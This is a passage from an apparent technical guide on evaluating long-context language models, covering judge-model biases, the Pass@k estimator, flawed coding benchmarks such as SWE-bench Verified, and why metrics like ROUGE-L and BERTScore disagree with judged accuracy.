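Judge models can also favor copied text. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) used a judge model to decide which of two summaries was closer in topic to the source documents. On a set of scientific texts, the judge preferred an untuned model to one fine-tuned for the task, apparently because the untuned model copied heavily from the first paragraph of its sources. The researchers suggest that copied text seems smoother. The question probably contributed too, because a paragraph copied from a source is close to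 it in topic. A question about coverage would have given the judge more reason to reject the copied text.

### Changing the judge changes the score

An and colleagues used both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as judges. With GPT-4 as the judge, Longchat 1.5 had a win rate of 33.6 percent and ChatGLM2 had 30.2 percent, a gap of about three points. With GPT-3.5, the win rates were 44.9 and 24.6 percent, a gap of about 20 points. GPT-3.5 judged 85 more questions, so the change of judge may not account for all of the difference between the two gaps.

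Changing a judge model's settings can affect accuracy as much as changing the model. In LongJudgeBench, Qwen3-32B judged the structure of scientific surveys with 57.3 percent accuracy without guidance, but only 39.0 percent when it reasoned step by step first. Newer models aren't necessarily better judges. GPT-5.2 averaged 45.9 percent without guidance, 12 percentage points lower than Qwen3-Max.

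Yen and colleagues therefore use one dated version of GPT-4o for all their grading. This keeps scores comparable as long as the provider offers that version. HELMET also tests the same version, so it grades its own answers and might favour its own style. HELMET's procedure limits this risk, because checking whether a reference supports a sentence depends less on preference than choosing the better of two summaries.

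### Making judges more reliable

Anyone can keep a copy of an open judge model, so it remains usable even if its developer withdraws it. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), which studies attacks that make models write more than they need to, uses Llama 3.1 8B to grade summaries of 200 legal documents. The summaries come from a Qwen model, so the researchers chose a judge from another family. They give the judge the source document and tell it that length is irrelevant. To avoid random variation between runs, they calculate each score from the probabilities the judge assigns to its next token.

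All of this makes the scores reproducible, but the judge could still be wrong. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 29.7 percent on ContextualJudgeBench, where guessing scores 25 percent. Scoring one summary at a time is a different task from that benchmark, and an average over 200 documents can reveal a large change in quality even if individual scores are inaccurate, but small differences would be much less trustworthy.

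Xu and colleagues combined the votes of three judges and found that the panel rarely did better than its best member. Agreement between the judges was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of just over 0.2 even on the easiest test. Asking the same judge ten times and taking the majority vote also made little difference. A panel isn't necessarily more accurate than a single judge, but it can prevent one company's model from deciding the result alone.

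A small model trained to check facts may be a better use of the money. In ContextualJudgeBench, the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck picked the more faithful summary 70.4 percent of the time, compared with 59.2 percent for o1. MiniCheck scores each summary separately, so the order of the summaries can't affect the result. This also makes the comparison less favourable to MiniCheck than it seems, because guessing would get 50 percent without order effects instead of 25.

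Testers need some human verdicts from their own task, whichever judge model they choose. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares each judge model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. A model is considered within the human range if its score is within one standard deviation of the human level. This is fairer than requiring perfect agreement, which people don't reach either.

Human verdicts can also correct a judge's scores. Suppose people check a sample of claims, and the judge accepts a share *a* of the true ones and a share *b* of the false ones. If it accepts a share *q* of all the claims in a model's summaries, then

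estimated share of true claims = (*q* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

A lenient judge might accept 95 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones. If it accepts 89.5 percent of one model's claims and 84 percent of another's, the estimated shares of true claims are 90 and 80 percent. The judge's leniency reduces the gap between the models from 10 points to 5.5.

The correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on every model's summaries. If it is more lenient towards fluent writing, *b* will be higher for the more fluent model, so the sample should include summaries from each model and at each document length. The sample also needs enough false claims. If 10 percent of claims are false, a sample of 200 contains only about 20 false ones, and an estimate of 40 percent for *b* would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Testers can plant false claims to get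 more data, but a planted error may be easier to spot than one a model makes.

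## Pass@k for code that can be run

Two correct programs can look very different, but a computer can run both and check what they do, so a judge model is unnecessary when tests are available. A unit test runs part of a program on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. For a program that calculates court filing deadlines, a test might supply a judgment date and a ten-day limit and check the resulting deadline.

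A model's code varies from one attempt to the next, so testers have to decide how many attempts to allow. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes all the tests.

### Deriving the estimator

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used Pass@k to evaluate Codex, an early OpenAI code model, on 164 short Python problems. They drew 200 samples per problem and used all of them, because drawing only *k* samples and checking whether any passes gives a result that depends heavily on luck.

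Suppose *c* of *n* samples pass. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* samples out of *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of them contain only failures. Therefore

Pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

averaged over all problems. Any *k* of the samples would have been a fair trial of *k* attempts. The formula averages over every such trial, so it is unbiased and less noisy than a single trial.

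With *n* = 10 and *c* = 3, Pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For three attempts, 35 of the 120 possible sets of three samples contain only failures, so Pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 0.71. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.30)³ gives 0.66. It underestimates Pass@3 on average because it allows the same sample to be drawn more than once.

The same counting gives the chance that all *k* attempts pass, C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). Here only one of the 120 possible choices consists of three passes, so the chance is about 0.008.

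Someone who accepts the model's first answer should look at Pass@1. Pass@3 matters to a programmer who has good tests and can discard failures. The all-attempts score suits a job that runs unattended every night and has to work each time. Two invented models show how far these can diverge:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | All three pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 30% of the problems and never the others | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
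| Has a 30% chance on every problem | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.03 |

A high Pass@k is hard to take advantage of because most users don't have a full set of tests. One version of Codex solved 37.7 percent of the problems with one sample and 77.5 percent when Chen, Tworek and colleagues used the tests to pick the best of 100. When they instead picked the sample with the highest average token probability, it solved 44.5 percent.

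Pass@k also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a low temperature the samples resemble each other, so extra attempts add little. For a small Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for Pass@1 and 0.8 for Pass@100. If a developer reports the best result for each, the two numbers come from different temperature settings.

The number of samples varies too. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the developers of the StarCoder model drew 200 samples from some models and 20 from others. Drawing fewer samples makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. On a problem that a model solves 30 percent of the time, the standard error of Pass@1 is about 3 percentage points with 200 samples and 10 with 20.

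### Finding the right files

Each Codex problem fits on a page, but in a large repository a model has to find the relevant files before it can write anything. If a user reports that deadlines ignore public holidays, the fault could be in the date calculation, the list of holidays or the code that loads the list.

Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues (2025), in *LongCodeBench*, tested reading and repair separately, with inputs from 32,000 to a million tokens. One task has 443 multiple-choice questions about repositories. The other has 600 real bugs, 100 at each of six lengths. For each bug, the model receives the files that the original programmers changed, mixed with random files from the same repository, and has to write a patch (a list of lines to remove and add). The patch counts only if every test passes. These are percentages for models from 2024 and 2025:

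| Model | Questions, 32,000 tokens | Questions, 256,000 | Questions, 1 million | Bugs, 32,000 tokens | Bugs, 256,000 | Bugs, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.5 | 66.6 | | 29 | 3 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 | 23 | 24 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 80.0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Claude answered questions about as well at 256,000 tokens as at 32,000, but it fixed far fewer bugs at the longer length. The bugs differ at each length, so harder bugs could explain some of the drop. They are unlikely to be the main reason, because Gemini fixed 24 percent of the bugs at 256,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 did best on the questions but fixed almost no bugs at any length, which suggests that it struggled more with writing patches in the required format than with long inputs.

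*ReCUBE* (Hong, Ascoli and Choi, 2026) gives more direct evidence that finding the right files matters. It removes the bodies of the functions in one file and asks a model to rewrite them using the rest of the code, which averages about 71,000 tokens. With all of this code in the prompt, GPT-5 passed every test for 37.57 percent of the files and GPT-5 Mini for 33.43 percent. GPT-5 Mini scored 31.22 percent when it had to search the repository with ordinary commands, and 38.78 percent when it had tools that showed where other files used the missing functions. The tools also checked syntax, which may account for part of the gain.

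### Repository tests in 2026

Most repository tests now let the model work as an agent that opens files and runs commands, so the code never has to fit into the context window all at once. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bugs from 12 Python projects, and SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks of the same kind. *SWE-Nexus* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) removes a median of 35 functions from a repository and has the agent restore their functionality. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a specification and an empty folder, which tests long output much more than long input.

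The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in one attempt. The first two columns of scores come from *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026).

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | SWE-Nexus | E2E-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0 | 79.2 | | 67.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2 | 64.6 | | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6 | 58.6 | 33.7 | 46.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.8 | 62.1 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

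GLM-5.2 matched or slightly beat GPT-5.5 on the three tests that start from existing code, but solved less than half as many tasks as GPT-5.5 when it had to write all the code itself. A single coding score would hide that difference. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

These scores also depend on the agent program, the software that connects the model to the repository. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 8 percent of SWE-Bench Pro with one agent program and 45 percent with another. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 solved 49 and 54 percent with the same two programs.

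### Comparing code without running it

Running code takes time and needs a working copy of each project, so some benchmarks compare the text instead. *RepoCoder* (2023) uses edit similarity:

edit similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer text,

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. Suppose the reference line is `return due <= today`. The line `return due >= today` does the opposite, but it differs by one character in 19 and scores 0.95. The line `return today >= due` means the same as the reference, needs nine edits and scores 0.53.

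Bai and colleagues used edit similarity in LongBench to score two tasks in which a model writes the next line of code. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the much smaller LongChat 7B both averaged 54.1 on these tasks, although GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 13 points higher on LongBench as a whole. LongChat may have been as good at predicting one line, but we can't tell from edit similarity because it doesn't measure how many of the lines would have worked.

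Studies disagree on how well edit similarity predicts test results. *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023) found that the two rose together across sizes of one model family, CodeGen, and recommended edit similarity as an alternative. *Codev-Bench* (2024) compared different models and found that in most cases edit similarity did not reflect code quality. Both findings could be right, because larger versions of one model tend to improve at everything, while models from different developers also differ in style.

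The score is especially misleading for repairs, which leave most of the code unchanged. In one set of editing tasks that *Excision Score* (2025) examined, the reference solution changed about 21 percent of the code on average. A model that returned the original code would therefore score about 0.79.

*MHRC-Bench* (2026), a test of hardware code, still reports edit similarity along with exact matches. When one fine-tuned model got 2,048 tokens of context instead of 1,024, its exact-match score rose by 3 to 5 points in all four languages, while its edit similarity fell by 2 to 7 points. A developer using only edit similarity would have concluded that the extra context hurt.

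### When the tests are wrong

Passing the tests proves only that the code does what the tests check. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified, which rejected 19.78 percent of the patches that had passed. The top score fell from 78.80 to 62.20 percent, and the leading agent dropped to fifth place.

The true share of wrong patches is probably lower, because stronger tests can also reject valid code (*Patch correctness in automated program repair*, 2026). SWE-ABS found 53 tasks whose new tests depended on details of the reference solution, and corrected them before computing the main result. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8 percent of passing patches were wrong. On newer benchmarks, the added tests in *TestJack* (2026) failed 63.6 percent of previously passing runs, but a closer audit of each run confirmed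 only about half of those failures.

Weak tests inflate Pass@k more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose all of a model's answers to a problem are wrong, but 2 percent of them pass the tests. Its Pass@1 is 0.02, and its Pass@100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87.

Other tests reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but the bug report doesn't mention that name, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails.

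Those flaws affect about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that scores 96 percent fails only 20 tasks, so it must pass at least 62 of the flawed ones. It may pass some of them by guessing well, but OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. The 96 percent scores in the table are therefore probably due in part to memorization.

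OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests accept incomplete fixes.

Tests written specifically for evaluation seem to do better. For E2E-SWE, Ding and colleagues wrote new tests that check only behaviour stated in the specification or standard in the field. A judge model then examined the failures among 744 attempts and attributed 29 to faults in the task. Correcting for these would have turned 16 failures (2.2 percent of all attempts) into passes. The judge, Claude Opus 5, was also one of the models tested, so it would be worth having a human check a sample of its judgments.

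### Several attempts at a document

Testers can allow several attempts at any task with an answer key. LongBench Pro (Chen et al., January 2026) reports two scores besides the average of three runs. Best-of-N is the highest score among the attempts, and Pass@N is the share of items with at least one completely correct answer. If three attempts at a list of conflicting clauses have F1 scores of 0.62, 0.80 and 0.67, the average is 0.70, Best-of-3 is 0.80 and Pass@3 is 0.

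Gemini 2.5 Pro had a Pass@3 of 10.68 percent on the hardest items. Its average score on them was 50.77, mostly from partly correct answers. The Pass@3 is low partly because Gemini's own failures helped determine which items counted as the hardest.

With extra attempts, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking improved much more than Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which soon stopped improving. But a lawyer with three lists of conflicting clauses has no tests to run to choose between them. Checking each listed pair against the contracts would expose false conflicts, but it wouldn't show which list is complete. For documents, Best-of-N is therefore an upper limit on what better selection could achieve, and users shouldn't expect to reach it.

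### Why these scores don't mix

The average of a best-of-several score and single-attempt accuracy doesn't describe any actual way of using the model. Even the chance levels differ, since guessing among four options scores 25 percent in one attempt but 58 percent (1 − 0.75³) under Pass@3.

The number of attempts can also change which model wins. In SWE-Nexus, GLM-5 solved 16.8 percent of the tasks in one attempt and Qwen3.5-Plus solved 12.8 percent. When Yu and colleagues allowed four attempts, Qwen led by 23.0 to 20.2. Suppose both models also had 60 percent accuracy on questions about documents. If we averaged that accuracy with the one-attempt scores, GLM-5 would lead by 38.4 to 36.4, but with the four-attempt scores Qwen would lead by 41.5 to 40.1. Leads this small may be partly luck, but a reader who saw only the averages wouldn't know that the order depended on the number of attempts.

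The simplest remedy is to use single attempts in any comparison across tasks. Hong and colleagues note that repository benchmarks have already moved in this direction because repeated attempts cost too much. Pass@k can go in a separate column that states *k*, *n* and the temperature. Code scores belong in their own column anyway, since they correlate weakly with other long-context abilities.

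## Where the scores disagree, and why

Suppose model A beats model B on multiple-choice questions about court files, but B beats A on summaries of the same files. The summary metric may be inaccurate, for example because it marks A down for good summaries that don't use the same words as the reference. In that case, the tester should replace the metric. The options in the multiple-choice questions may have helped A more than B, in which case the tester should change the question format. Or A may really be better at finding facts and B at combining them, in which case the tester should report both scores.

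### When the metric misreads the text

Scoring the same answers with two methods can reveal a bad metric. In *Can Long-Context Language Models Understand Long Contexts?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this for LooGLE. They gave GPT-4 different amounts of each document and asked questions whose evidence was spread across the whole text. A judge model then decided whether each answer meant the same as the reference.

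| Tokens of the document | Judged accuracy | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 38.34 | 12.89 | 10.01 | 85.77 |
| 16,000 | 47.55 | 14.90 | 11.91 | 86.36 |
| 24,000 | 50.61 | 13.90 | 10.60 | 86.16 |
| 32,000 | 54.65 | 14.60 | 11.12 | 86.07 |

Judged accuracy rose by 16 points, while BERTScore rose by 0.3. All three similarity metrics peaked at 16,000 tokens, so a developer relying on any of them would have concluded that reading the other half of the input did not help.

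One likely reason is that failed answers can still score well on similarity metrics. Li and colleagues report that a version of GPT-4 with a window of only 8,000 tokens often replied that the text did not provide the information. If the reference answer is "the builder gave notice on 14 March", the reply "the text does not say when the builder gave notice" has a ROUGE-L of 0.47 because it repeats the question, while the correct answer "14 March" gets only 0.44.

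A flat similarity score is sometimes correct, though. When GPT-4 summarized research papers, the judge gave its summaries 82.75 with 8,000 tokens of input and 82.84 with 32,000, and ROUGE-L hardly changed either. The extra text made little difference because Li and colleagues had cut the middle out of long papers, so even the shortest input included the introduction and conclusion, which contain the main points.

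BERTScore also did badly at comparing models. Of the eight systems that answered the LooGLE questions, ChatGLM2-6B had the highest BERTScore, 85.78, although the judge accepted only 11.50 percent of its answers. GPT-4 with the 32,000-token window had the highest judged accuracy, 54.09 percent, but came fifth on BERTScore with 80.16. Across the eight systems, the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) with judged accuracy was 0.55 for BERTScore and 0.90 for ROUGE-L.

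The figure for ROUGE-L is uncertain because Li and colleagues report GPT-4's results with 32,000 tokens in two tables, and the similarity scores don't match. ROUGE-L is 24.04 in one table and 14.60 in the other, while BERTScore is 80.16 and 86.07. Judged accuracy is nearly the same in both (54.09 and 54.65), so the answers were probably of similar quality but scored with different settings. If we use the lower ROUGE-L, GPT-4 drops from first place to fifth and the rank correlation falls to 0.62. The discrepancy doesn't affect the trend with input length, because all the GPT-4 scores in the table above come from the same comparison.

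Yen and colleagues found a similar problem in HELMET's summaries of legal cases, which they scored with ROUGE-L and with claim-level F1:

| Model | ROUGE-L, 8,000 tokens | ROUGE-L, 128,000 | Claim-level F1, 8,000 tokens | Claim-level F1, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.2 | 23.8 | 43.0 | 53.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.5 | 19.8 | 43.8 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 24.7 | 38.8 | 38.8 |
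| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.1 | 22.0 | 15.2 | 15.1 |

With 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on ROUGE-L but 15 points lower on claims. Another table in the same paper gives a 9-point gap in claims, so the exact difference is uncertain. Llama 3.2 1B beat Claude on ROUGE-L but had only about a third of Claude's claim score. Lawsuit summaries share a lot of standard phrasing, such as court names and the terms for filing and dismissing a case, which may be why a model can get a normal ROUGE-L score while missing most of what happened.

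We have good reason to trust the claim scores over ROUGE-L here, because people who checked a sample of the judge's decisions mostly agreed with them. GPT-4o's claim scores also rise as it reads more of the case, as we would expect from a model that can use a long input.

A metric can also misrank one model while ranking the rest well. Yen and colleagues scored 15 models' answers to questions about books and film scripts with token-level F1 and with their judge. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.94. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower than Llama 3.2 3B on F1 (16.2 versus 23.8), while the judge scored it higher (43.3 versus 36.7). Yen and colleagues attribute Claude's low F1 to the conversational text it added around its answers. A high correlation across many models therefore doesn't guarantee that a metric will rank any two of them correctly.

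It is harder to say which score is wrong in AcademicEval, where models write parts of research papers. These are results for abstracts, with inputs of about 28,000 tokens:

| Model | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Judge prefers it to the real abstract, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 26.6 | 62.6 | 41.2 |
| Mixtral | 24.7 | 61.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 23.3 | 61.3 | 72.7 |
| Gemma 7B, with a search tool | 23.1 | 60.1 | 12.7 |

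Hermes came first on ROUGE-L, but the judge preferred Mixtral and Qwen. Lengthening the input to 9,000 tokens slightly raised Hermes's ROUGE-L, to 26.1, but cut its win rate by 20 points, to 61.1 percent.

ROUGE-L measures how closely an abstract resembles the real one, while the judge in Zhang and colleagues' test compared the two on qualities such as novelty, factual accuracy and academic style. A model can only win that comparison by writing something different from the real abstract. Hermes may have imitated the real abstracts more closely. Imitation is a less convincing explanation for Gemma and Qwen, which were 0.2 points apart on ROUGE-L and 60 points apart with the judge. Either ROUGE-L missed a large difference in quality or the judge had a strong bias, and human ratings of a few dozen abstracts would probably show which.

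One of the AcademicEval results may be a typing error. When testing how well models write paper titles, Zhang and colleagues added two example papers to the input. With random examples from the same field, Mixtral's win rate was 45.6 percent and Hermes's was 62.5. With examples by the authors' collaborators, Mixtral's was 62.7 and Hermes's was 45.4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that related examples can help Mixtral. But Mixtral gained exactly 17.1 points and Hermes lost exactly 17.1, while ROUGE-L moved by less than a point for both. The last two win rates may have been entered in the wrong columns.

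### When the answer format changes the difficulty

To measure the effect of the format, researchers need to ask the same question in two ways. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, did this with MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two sets of difficult academic questions. They removed the options, had models answer in their own words, and used another model to judge whether each answer matched the correct option. The judge model agreed with human graders about as well as they agreed with each other, so grading errors are unlikely to explain much of the result.

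Removing the answer options changed the ranking of the 17 models. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs dropped considerably. Llama 4 Scout dropped on GPQA-Diamond, while some smaller commercial models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up. Scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 percent across models.

Answer options make questions easier in at least two ways. A model can sometimes recognize the correct option without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to answer from the options alone, and it got 41 percent right on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would get 10 percent. Options also give a model a second chance. The researchers noticed that models often worked out their own answer first and, if it wasn't listed, tried again or checked the options one by one.

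Two formats with similar average scores may not measure the same thing. Chandak and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-7B hard math problems in several formats. Its accuracy was about 52 percent when it answered freely, and about 50 percent when it saw each option separately and had to accept the right one and reject all the others. But the two formats often gave different results for the same problem. Scott's pi, which corrects agreement for chance much as Cohen's kappa does, was only 0.43 between the results of the separate-option format and correctly graded free answers. Between ordinary multiple choice and the same free answers it was 0.26, mostly because the model picked the right option for problems it couldn't solve on its own.

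These experiments excluded more than half of the MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond questions because they were too vague without their answer options or had several correct answers. That left 126 GPQA-Diamond questions, so a score near 60 percent has a margin of error of almost nine points. Some of the changes in ranking were statistically significant, but many of the smaller ones could be due to chance.

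The questions were also short, with no document to read. Options might help even more with a long document, because the model can search the text for them. If a question about the court file lists four dates, a model can look up each one and see which belongs to a notice of delay. Without the options, it has to work out which of perhaps a hundred dates matters. Li and colleagues found that yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions tended to be easier in LooGLE than open-ended ones, but the questions themselves differed, not just their format.

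∞Bench, another long-context benchmark, comes closer to the comparison we need. It has both multiple-choice and free-text questions about novels, with the characters' names changed. The two sets of questions are different, so the scores can't show exactly what the options contribute. But Yen and colleagues ran both sets with and without two worked examples in the prompt. The examples had a placeholder where the novel would be, so they mostly showed the model what an answer should look like. These are average scores over three runs with inputs of 128,000 tokens:

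| Model | Multiple choice, no examples | Multiple choice, two examples | Free text, no examples | Free text, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.6 | 83.3 | 46.4 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 29.8 | 48.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.9 | 77.1 | 48.2 | 49.9 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 73.7 | 76.3 | 49.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.0 | 69.3 | 28.8 | 47.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 37.9 |

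Without examples, the August version of GPT-4o was about level with Gemini 1.5 Flash on multiple choice but 18 points behind in free text. With two examples, the free-text gap shrank to 1.3 points, so nearly all of it came from how GPT-4o had written its answers rather than from a weaker ability to produce them.

The metric also contributed to the gap. Yen and colleagues scored the free-text answers with ROUGE F1, which penalizes long answers, so scoring with a judge model might have shown a much smaller gap even without examples. We can't use the table to separate the effects of format and metric, because the examples changed the answers.

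The order of the models still differs between the two kinds of question. With examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro led on multiple choice by six points but came fourth in free text. The free-text order is weak evidence of which model is better, because the five commercial models scored within 4.2 points of each other in free text, and the standard deviation of a single model's score between runs was as high as 4.4 points.

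A bad prompt, or a bad program for reading the answers, can hide almost all of a model's ability. With ∞Bench's original code, Llama 3.2 3B scored 2.2 percent on multiple choice, much worse than guessing. After Yen and colleagues rewrote both, it scored 42.0 percent. Their prompt included worked examples, but the model still scored 36.0 percent without them, so most of the gain came from the other changes.

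Strong models also lose points for not following instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for ranking passages by relevance fell from 75.2 with 8,000 tokens to 7.2 with 128,000. Yen and colleagues read its outputs and found that it often answered the question directly instead of listing the passages in order. They argue that a benchmark should penalize this, because users need models to follow instructions. That is reasonable if a program has to process the list, but a score of 7.2 is weak evidence of whether Claude could tell which passages were relevant.

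Timeline questions in LooGLE had the same problem. The scoring program couldn't read the format of 77 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, so it counted them as the worst possible order. The model's average error, based on how far each event was from its correct position, was 3.58 for all answers but 1.05 for the readable ones. The readable answers may have been to easier questions, but the judge model accepted 56 percent of all GPT-3.5 Turbo's timelines, compared with 64 percent for GPT-4 with the larger window. GPT-3.5 Turbo was clearly much better at this task than the program's score suggested.

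LongGenBench (2024) changes the format differently, by packing many questions into one prompt for a single long reply. Suppose a tester asks 30 questions about the court file and the model skips question 12. If it numbers the remaining answers without leaving a gap, the program will compare each of them with the wrong key. The model could then score 11 out of 30, or 37 percent, after answering 29 questions correctly. Asking the same 30 questions one at a time would show how much of the loss came from writing one long reply.

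### When the abilities really differ

L-Eval contains the best-known case where a disagreement between scores may reflect a real difference in ability. Vicuna 1.5 13B, which its developers had trained on long conversations, beat Llama 2 13B on the closed-ended (exam) tasks but lost to it on the open-ended ones. Some smaller models in the table help explain why. The win rate is against GPT-3.5 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge.

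| Model | Tokens it could read | Exam average | Win rate, open-ended | ROUGE-L, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 4,000 | 39.01 | 42.44 | 24.07 |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 16,000 | 43.46 | 34.11 | 19.69 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,000 | 33.12 | 40.10 | 24.25 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 16,000 | 36.39 | 25.52 | 18.05 |
| Llama 2 7B, stretched window | 16,000 | 33.74 | 22.13 | 11.50 |
| Vicuna 1.3 7B | 2,000 | 30.01 | 29.42 | 16.17 |
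| Longchat 7B | 16,000 | 31.58 | 33.68 | 20.59 |

The metric is unlikely to be the cause. Llama 2 scored higher than Vicuna 1.5 on the open-ended tasks under GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and ROUGE-L, at both model sizes. Human raters also favored Llama 2 when comparing the 7B models. When the questions gave the length of the reference answer, the raters gave Vicuna's answers the lowest mark 125 times out of 255, compared with 53 times for Llama 2.

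Chance is a more plausible explanation for the gap between the 13B models. GPT-4 judged only 96 questions, so the margin of error on the difference between two win rates is roughly ten points, and the gap was about eight. The 7B models had a gap of nearly 15 points in the same direction, which is much harder to explain by chance.

An and colleagues think this happens because models with extended windows lose track of long inputs and stop following instructions, and that scores on exam questions drop less because the training data probably contained many similar questions. To support this, they counted invalid outputs, meaning answers that didn't follow the instruction. For the extended Llama 2 model, these rose sharply once inputs exceeded 4,000 tokens, while GPT-3.5 Turbo with a 16,000-token window produced very few at any length.

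The stretched version of Llama 2 7B fits this explanation well. It is the ordinary Llama 2 7B with no further training, but with a change to how it represents word positions so that it can accept 16,000 tokens. Its exam average stayed about the same, while its win rate fell from 40.10 to 22.13 percent. Differences in training can't explain the drop, but the stretching itself may have damaged the model's writing, even on short inputs. An and colleagues could have tested this by giving the stretched model only 4,000 tokens.

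Longchat 7B's win rate, by contrast, rose from 29.94 percent when it could read only the first 2,000 tokens of each document to 33.68 percent when it could read 16,000. If long inputs had badly confused it, we would expect the win rate to fall, although seeing more of the document might have made up for some confusion. Longchat had been trained on long conversations, so the problem may be limited to models whose developers extended the context window without enough training.

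Vicuna 1.5 and Llama 2 are also hard to compare because their chat training differed. An and colleagues treat Llama 2 as Vicuna's short-context version, but they tested the chat model that Meta trained from Llama 2, while Vicuna's developers trained the underlying Llama 2 model on different conversations. Llama 2 may therefore write better answers because of its chat training, whatever the length of the input. Vicuna 1.3 and Longchat are a fairer pair, because An and colleagues describe Longchat as Vicuna's long-context version. Longchat did better on both kinds of task, so the ranking did not reverse.

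Vicuna 1.5's advantage on the exam tasks doesn't seem to come only from its longer window. Its 13B version beat Llama 2 by 68.40 to 60.96 on the English test, where the documents average 3,907 tokens and so mostly fit in Llama 2's window. Vicuna may have been better at multiple-choice questions.

The reversal probably reflects a real difference between these models, but the evidence that longer inputs caused it is weak. The answer format could also have contributed. L-Eval's exam tasks and open-ended tasks use different questions and mostly different documents, so we don't know how Vicuna would have done on the open-ended questions with four options to choose from.

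HELMET has a cleaner example of two abilities that don't always go together. In one of its tasks, a model answers a question and cites the passages that support each sentence. HELMET scores the same output separately for correctness and for citations, so the question, document and answer format are identical for both scores. Across 35 models, Yen and colleagues found that the two scores were not strongly correlated. Evidently, a model can find the right facts without being able to cite their sources. Some of the difference still comes from how well models follow instructions, since Claude often left out the citation markers.

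LooGLE shows how two models can have different strengths when the same judge grades free-text answers from both. One is GPT-4 with a window of 8,000 tokens, and the other is the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo with 16,000:

| Type of question | GPT-4, 8,000 tokens | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering several facts | 31.89 | 36.86 |
| Putting events in order | 61.36 | 55.73 |
| Calculation | 22.54 | 24.73 |
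| Comprehension and reasoning | 45.78 | 51.09 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4 on three types of question, probably because its input could include more of the document. GPT-4 scored higher on timeline questions. These list the events to be sorted, so a model that reasons well may be able to work out part of the order without finding every event in the text. An average would hide these differences, which are useful to someone choosing between the two models.

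### How to find the cause

If model A leads model B on multiple choice by 84 to 76, but B leads on summaries with a ROUGE-L of 25 to 21, a tester can separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time.

The first step is to score the same summaries again by checking each claim against the court file. A person who knows the file should check some of the claims too. If A now leads by 62 to 55, the ROUGE-L scores were misleading and the reversal is gone. The tester shouldn't generate new summaries for this step, because a change in the scores could then come from the new text.

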